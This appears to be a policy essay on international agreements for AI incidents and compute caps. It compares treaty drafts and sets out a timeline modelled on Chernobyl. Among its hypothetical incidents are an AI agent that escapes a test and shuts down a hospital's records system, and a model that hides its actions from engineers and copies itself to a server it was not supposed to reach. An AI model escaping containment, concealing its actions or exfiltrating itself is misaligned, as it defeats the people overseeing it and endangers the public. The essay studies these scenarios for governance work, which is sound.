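The UN's new scientific panel on AI met for the first time in July 2026, according to Chesterman, but its job is to assess evidence rather than negotiate. The US-China dialogue can negotiate but has no technical staff of its own. The national bodies that would have to supply them vary widely. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. China has no single equivalent. Its internet regulator recently began to require safety tests and protection against loss of control, but it shares oversight with several ministries and the state planning commission.

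The hotline memorandum and the 1986 notification convention give negotiators plenty to copy for a warning system, but they have much less to copy for limits on development. Chesterman regards the lack of "red lines" on AI that people could not control or contain as the main gap in global rules. Governments could write such a line without a crisis, but they would also need a way to tell whether a model had crossed it, and to agree on the answer.

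### Three hypothetical incidents

These conditions would combine differently depending on the incident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down the records system of a hospital group in Shanghai for three days. Patients and Chinese officials would know within hours that something was wrong. The company would learn of its part when it checked its own records, and the US government might hear from China before it heard from the company.

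If an American company's AI agent broke into Chinese systems by mistake, Chinese officials might at first blame American spies, since the intrusion would look much like an attack. If the company admitted the mistake quickly, blame would move to the company and to the American government for supervising it badly. The incident would favour an agreement on prompt warnings and practical rules for tests, such as keeping agents off the open internet. The American and Soviet navies agreed on similar rules in 1972, when both had reason to expect further collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues think that narrow, technical crises in a sector such as health or finance may be easier to coordinate on than general disruption, because experts can take the lead.

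The public would have to feel the effects of an AI accident for it to prompt an agreement. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which shut its pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. An attack on Ukraine's electricity network in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours, but it is much less known outside the security profession. Even a visible accident might lead each government only to strengthen its own hospitals' defences, as happened after WannaCry.

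An AI-assisted outbreak would take a very different course. Suppose a small group uses an AI model to help engineer a virus and then releases it. Doctors would notice the illness first, and WHO might hear within days, but nobody would know about the AI for months, if ever. The virus might look like a natural one, the AI company might not have kept the conversations, and a careful group would use a downloaded model that it could run in private.

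People would blame the country where the first cases appeared, then perhaps a laboratory, and the AI developer last. China and the United States have already argued over who was to blame for COVID-19 without settling the question. The most likely agreements would cover disease surveillance, vaccine supplies and checks on companies that make DNA to order. Governments would probably use more AI during the emergency, to find drugs and track the virus, so many voters would find a ban on the technology perverse.

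A disaster might not lead even to rules on the obvious hazard. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the possibility of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 did not end experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions. The two men come close to saying that it has no benefits, which researchers in the field would dispute, but they are right that millions of deaths did not lead to an international agreement on it.

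In the third case, engineers at a frontier company find that one of their models has been hiding its actions from them for weeks and has copied itself to a server it was not supposed to reach. They shut it down, and nothing outside the company breaks. Only a few dozen people might know. The company would have strong reasons to keep quiet, because if the incident became known it would lose customers and perhaps its freedom to train the next model. American law would not specifically require it to tell the government. Chinese authorities have more power to demand the facts, but would have their own reasons not to share them abroad.

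If the story leaked, critics would blame the company, and rivals would say their own models were different. No foreign government would have a victim to speak for. The incident might lead to a national reporting law or to outside inspectors at the companies. An international agreement would be much less likely unless the news reached leaders directly and frightened them, as intelligence about Able Archer seems to have affected Reagan. Yet this incident would reveal the most about the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The hospital accident would reveal less about it but is the most likely to produce a treaty.

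### What forecasters expect

Few forecasts exist of how governments would respond, and most are rough. State of AI, an annual report on the industry, predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. By July 2026 no attack had done so. Anthropic's disclosure of the Chinese campaign led to letters from Congress and briefings for agencies, but no emergency session. The Security Council meeting that France convened that September was about AI in general, so it probably does not count.

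The forecasting platform Metaculus brought together AI specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the chances of a policy response with and without a warning shot. Aldred's report on the exercise defines a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that prompts a public statement of concern from at least one national leader. That threshold is low, and leaders have made many such statements about AI without reaching an agreement. The forecasters also expected policies on AI hardware to have a limited effect. They gave a 51 or 68 per cent chance, depending on the policy, that more than ten organisations or states would be at the forefront of AI in 2030.

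One forecaster who compared five kinds of past agreement estimated that a signed AI treaty would take about four years after leaders began to take the danger seriously, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years. This estimate already allows for frightened leaders negotiating unusually fast. The median lag in the nine historical cases compared earlier was 26 months, but all nine produced a text of some kind, and several of those texts required little.

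A group led by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, asked people who disagreed about AI how their views would change if a series of escalating warning shots killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage. Sceptics raised their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. Participants who were already worried lowered theirs, apparently because they expected the world to respond.

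## Writing agreement texts before an incident

After a serious AI accident, diplomats could copy a duty to warn from earlier agreements. For limits on AI development, they would have to turn to a few drafts by researchers, who disagree about who must join, how to check compliance, and when the limits should end.

### What makes a text ready to use

Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" texts, draft agreements that states can negotiate from as soon as a crisis comes. They set three requirements:

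- States should settle the core early, including the scope, the main obligations, the vocabulary and, in general terms, the response to violations.
- The rest should consist of modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the sector, the institutions and the kind of harm.
- Governments should be able to enforce the agreement through bodies that already exist, even if they add new ones.

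Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases common in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to their account, an American-led draft was complete years before enough governments supported it, so the final agreement came relatively quickly. Informal discussions alongside the official talks let delegates explore ideas without committing their governments.

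The Kigali case shows that a ready draft is useful, but not how useful one would be in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues name no emergency behind the amendment, and the draft alone did not persuade governments during the years of waiting. Negotiators were also amending an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which already had regular meetings and almost every country as a member, whereas AI has no such treaty to amend.

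The 1986 notification convention met the three requirements better, though not by design. Experts had settled most of its core a year before Chernobyl, states could opt out of binding dispute settlement, and the IAEA already existed to pass on warnings.

Wilkinson and colleagues advise states to agree on the core of a text in calm times and to leave complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the text. The second part of this advice is harder to follow. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement also postponed their hardest question, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they answer it. Postponing a question does much less harm when the rest of the agreement works without the answer, as the duty to warn of a nuclear accident worked without rules on compensation.

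International organisations can prepare without a treaty by writing their own emergency procedures. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could write similar procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Governments could also agree on "red lines" in advance, so that a known procedure would start when somebody crossed one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon.

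### Four proposals for limiting AI

Most proposals for limits focus on the computation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and officials can count and track chips more easily than they can measure what a model might do.

Miotti (2023), of the AI company Conjecture, drafted a full treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The draft is now mostly of historical interest, but later proposals use the same approach.

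*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for such agreements and recommends a "conditional" treaty. Under this treaty, developers could continue training a large model only if public auditors found the risk acceptable. The paper lists provisions for the treaty but does not draft its articles.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most complete draft agreement. Each of its 15 articles has a commentary and a list of precedents. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) started from a cap like MIRI's and asked how governments should decide when to relax it.

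| Proposal | Which models it covers | Main duties | Checks | Who must join | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Those trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation above 10²¹, ban above 10²⁴, tested plans for stopping a training run | States declare large stocks of chips; details of outside inspection left for later talks | Any two states | A future agency may lift the ban; six months' notice to withdraw |
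| Scholefield and colleagues | Those above a threshold set by AI safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Chip sales records, reports from cloud companies, inspections | The United States and China, for the treaty to be effective | Not set out |
| Scher and colleagues | Those trained with more than 10²² FLOP | Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴, limits on research | Registered chips, resident inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | No fixed term; 12 months' notice to withdraw |
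| Finke | Those above a cap like MIRI's | Keep to the cap while a new body proposes conditions for relaxing it | Left to other work | Assumes NATO members and China | After five years, or seven if extended; four months' notice to withdraw |

An incident would not trigger the duties in any of these proposals. One might give governments a reason to sign, but the rules would then apply to every large training run. Those rules would do little about an incident caused by an existing model escaping from a badly isolated test.

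The four proposals therefore cover limits in detail but include little about warnings, which governments have found much easier to agree on. Miotti included an international hotline, and Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the steps governments could take at once. They also sketch a hypothetical path to their full agreement. Washington and Beijing would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. The channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 belongs to the middle stage of this path.

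### What the thresholds would do

The effect of MIRI's thresholds depends on chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, in a little over a week, and the ban at 10²⁴ in about two years.

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 AI chips outside the monitoring system. Few individuals own more, since 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a secret project would need years to train a banned model on so few. Larger clusters would have to move into declared buildings that inspectors could visit.

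At the other extreme, 100,000 of these chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours at full speed. Real training is slower, but inspectors sent after a tip-off would still arrive too late. The MIRI draft therefore requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored run in person before it starts. Developers would have to report their training code and data in advance and could use only approved techniques. These requirements conflict with China's refusal, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, to let outsiders see confidential weights and training processes.

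The ban would also stop developers from training new models with as much computation as some existing models used. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times that amount. People could keep using these models, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act applies extra rules from 10²⁵, and President Biden's reporting order, since revoked, applied from 10²⁶.

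Even two drafts with the same numerical threshold can count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total in the developer's format. Many developers now train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so under Miotti's wording a company could argue that much of its work did not count. Experts could settle a definition like this long before a crisis, since it has little to do with politics.

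Scholefield and colleagues rely less on a single number. They propose a threshold that only selects models for closer examination, after which AI safety institutes judge the risk. But Britain's institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also leave open what would happen if American and Chinese auditors disagreed about the same model.

The researcher Luca Righetti suggests agreeing on tests that would persuade policymakers and the public. One example is a controlled trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. A model that does badly on a test of biological knowledge is probably not dangerous in that way, but a high score does not prove that it is. Governments could choose such a trial in advance and write into the agreement what a given result would require them to do.

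A weakness of MIRI's inspection rules is that the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. A "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected secret site, needs the consent of an executive council that at first has only these two members. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies as well, and propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

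The MIRI draft also allows states to use force if sanctions and other measures fail. A member could sabotage or attack facilities, even in a country that had not joined, if it had credible evidence that someone was using them to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly would strengthen deterrence and make it possible to limit when states may attack. The clause is probably the hardest in any of the drafts for governments to accept, because a rival might use it to claim a right to bomb their data centres.

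### How an agreement would end

Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specified conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave before that point. Many let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise it.

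Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The parties can still end the treaty if they all agree. Governments that are unsure how AI will develop may refuse to join an agreement without an exit clause.

Finke recommends a five-year term for the cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. This arrangement gives governments time to learn before they decide, but it favours those that want the limits gone, because they can reject every proposed condition and wait. Keeping the cap in place until governments agreed would instead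 favour those that want to keep the limits, but fewer governments would be willing to sign.

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the ban. According to Finke, before it ended they would want strong protection against misuse, an internationally monitored development project, and broad agreement that methods of controlling superintelligence work.

The proposed notice periods for withdrawal address different risks. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement will catch up, and recommends four months because the fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues worry about the country that leaves, and recommend twelve months so that it has time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. Few governments would withdraw on those terms, so the clause would almost amount to a ban on leaving.

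Finke also considers relaxing the limits after a period without AI incidents, a condition that would be easy to measure. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a lack of incidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

### Drafting choices

Negotiators usually put disputed wording in square brackets, often with two or three alternatives. This keeps an argument over one phrase from holding up the rest and lets ministers see what they still have to decide. A draft on AI warnings could bracket the main disagreement about the US-China channel, which is whether governments must report any unauthorised access by an AI agent or only incidents that cause serious harm. Each alternative should work on its own if the others are dropped. Scher and colleagues use brackets differently, to mark definitions that experts would have to finish in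 an annex.

Another way to divide the work is to agree on a framework convention first and add protocols later, as governments did for ozone. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI, takes this form. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas advise listing the planned protocols at the start of an AI framework, with dates for negotiating them. Without dates, governments could sign the framework and never negotiate the parts that require them to give something up.

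The rules on entry into force determine who can stop an agreement after governments have written it. In 1996 India blocked consensus on the comprehensive test ban at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. By not ratifying it, opponents have kept the treaty out of force for three decades.

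Miotti's draft avoids this because it would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Any two states would do, however, so a ban on large models could enter into force without applying to anyone who builds them. Negotiators could instead require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. The United States hosts most AI supercomputers, so any share above half would still give it a veto.

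A duty to warn, unlike a limit on development, is useful as soon as a few countries accept it. A single agreement could therefore bring its warning duties into force after three ratifications, as the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did, and delay its limits on development until the leading powers had joined.

Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as several did with the 1986 convention on assistance. This suits duties that officials can carry out themselves, such as answering a telephone at any hour. It works less well for duties on private companies, because imposing them usually requires a law.

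AI rules will need frequent changes. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would need the executive council's approval after 30 days. Amendments to the articles would need only the council's consent, so the United States and China could rewrite every other member's obligations, and many governments would object to that. Tacit acceptance, which the IMO uses for technical rules on ships, would be a better model for thresholds and reporting forms because each state could still opt out.

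Agreements on AI also depend on national law. MIRI's draft requires each member to have an agency that can penalise banned research. A warning agreement requires less, but it needs at least a law that specifies which incidents companies must report, to which agency and how quickly, and that makes them keep the relevant records. The agency also needs permission to send information abroad. The drafters could attach a model law to the treaty so that parliaments would not have to start from nothing. Scholefield and colleagues would also let members of the public report harm from AI, which might reveal accidents that a company had missed or hidden.

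### The Chernobyl calendar applied to an AI accident

Suppose a hospital accident happens in Shanghai on 1 March 2027. If governments moved as fast as they did after Chernobyl in 1986, they would have an agreement on warnings by 1 August.

| Day | Date | After Chernobyl | What the AI talks would need by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26 March | The IAEA Board called for government experts | A known source, and a body able to open negotiations |
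| 86 | 26 May | Experts began drafting | A bracketed draft, a technical annex and delegates with instructions |
| 111 | 20 June | Experts agreed on both texts | Settled rules on what to report, when and in what confidence |
| 153 | 1 August | Governments adopted the conventions | A meeting able to adopt the text, officials authorised to sign and staffed contact points |

By day 25, governments would have to know which system caused the accident, but they would not need to know why it behaved as it did. Meeting that deadline depends on the company keeping records and on Washington passing the findings to Beijing promptly.

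Someone would also have to be able to call a meeting, as the IAEA's Board could in 1986. For AI, the US and China could start negotiating through their dialogue, and the UN General Assembly could start a wider negotiation. Governments could agree beforehand on a short mandate, a chairman acceptable to both the US and China, and a list of experts.

After an AI accident, a period like the 61 days before drafting began in 1986 would be governments' last chance to prepare an agreement text. Ministries of defence, trade and health would each have to approve their government's position. Lawyers would need a draft in all the working languages, and engineers would need an annex describing the kinds of incident to report. If governments prepared these documents before an accident, they might cut this stage to a few weeks.

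The experts in 1986 finished in 26 days, about 20 of them working days. If delegates settled one important dispute a day, they could settle about 20, so a draft that started with 60 disputed passages in brackets would not be ready in time. The hardest disputes would probably be over the threshold for a warning and how to protect company and military secrets.

Most of the remaining 42 days would go to review in national capitals. A treaty that included China and the United States might need only two signatures to take effect, whereas a worldwide one would need a conference or a session of the General Assembly. An American president could probably accept a simple duty to warn without a Senate vote, as Kennedy accepted the hotline. By 1 August each government should also have named an office that can be reached at any hour, and the American office would need a law or binding order requiring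 companies to report to it.

This calendar would not work for a ban on large training runs. Under the MIRI draft, members would have 120 days after entry into force just to find their large chip clusters, move them into declared buildings and submit a register. An appendix to the draft gives a slower schedule, in which officials register clusters of about 16 chips only in the second year. After Chernobyl, governments took eight years to agree on general rules for reactor safety, even though those rules did not require a similar search.

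### Objections to drafting in advance

A text written in advance may fit the previous crisis better than the next one. The 1985 nuclear guidelines had this problem, but experts in 1986 could drop the criterion that did not suit Chernobyl and keep most of the rest. Drafters can reduce the problem by describing effects, such as damage to an essential service in another country, instead of listing technologies. This is harder for a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues accept that a new kind of AI that needed fewer chips would force members to revise their agreement and could make enforcement much harder.

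Another difficulty is that researchers, not governments, wrote all four AI proposals. Experts from 22 states wrote the IAEA's 1984 guidelines, so officials already knew them and had reason to defend them. A draft from a campaigning institute lacks that support, and diplomats may suspect its purpose. A smaller country could sponsor a draft agreement on incident warnings. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands and Sweden joined the United States in asking for a nuclear convention. Such sponsorship would help less with an agreement to limit AI, as Switzerland found when it tried to strengthen nuclear safety rules that other countries would have to pay for.

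The longer drafts would also require governments to give up a great deal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, put secrets at risk and cost industry money. They think world leaders who understood the danger might want such a text. If that happened, having the definitions, inspection rules and precedents in one place would save months. Until then, anyone promoting a modest agreement has reason to keep it separate from these drafts, because a government that fears a ban may refuse even a telephone line that looks like a first step towards it.

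The most serious problem with drafting may be that it can become an excuse for delay. After Three Mile Island, governments chose guidelines over a binding convention, so when Chernobyl exploded the Soviet Union had no general treaty duty to warn its neighbours. Officials who do not want AI rules could likewise welcome a long series of expert meetings.

Scholefield and colleagues identify several steps that need no international text, such as security audits and a requirement that cloud companies know who their customers are. Governments that support a warning agreement could also set a date to start applying the draft among themselves, whether or not an accident has happened. They would then have practice in using it, and other governments could join them without waiting for a conference.
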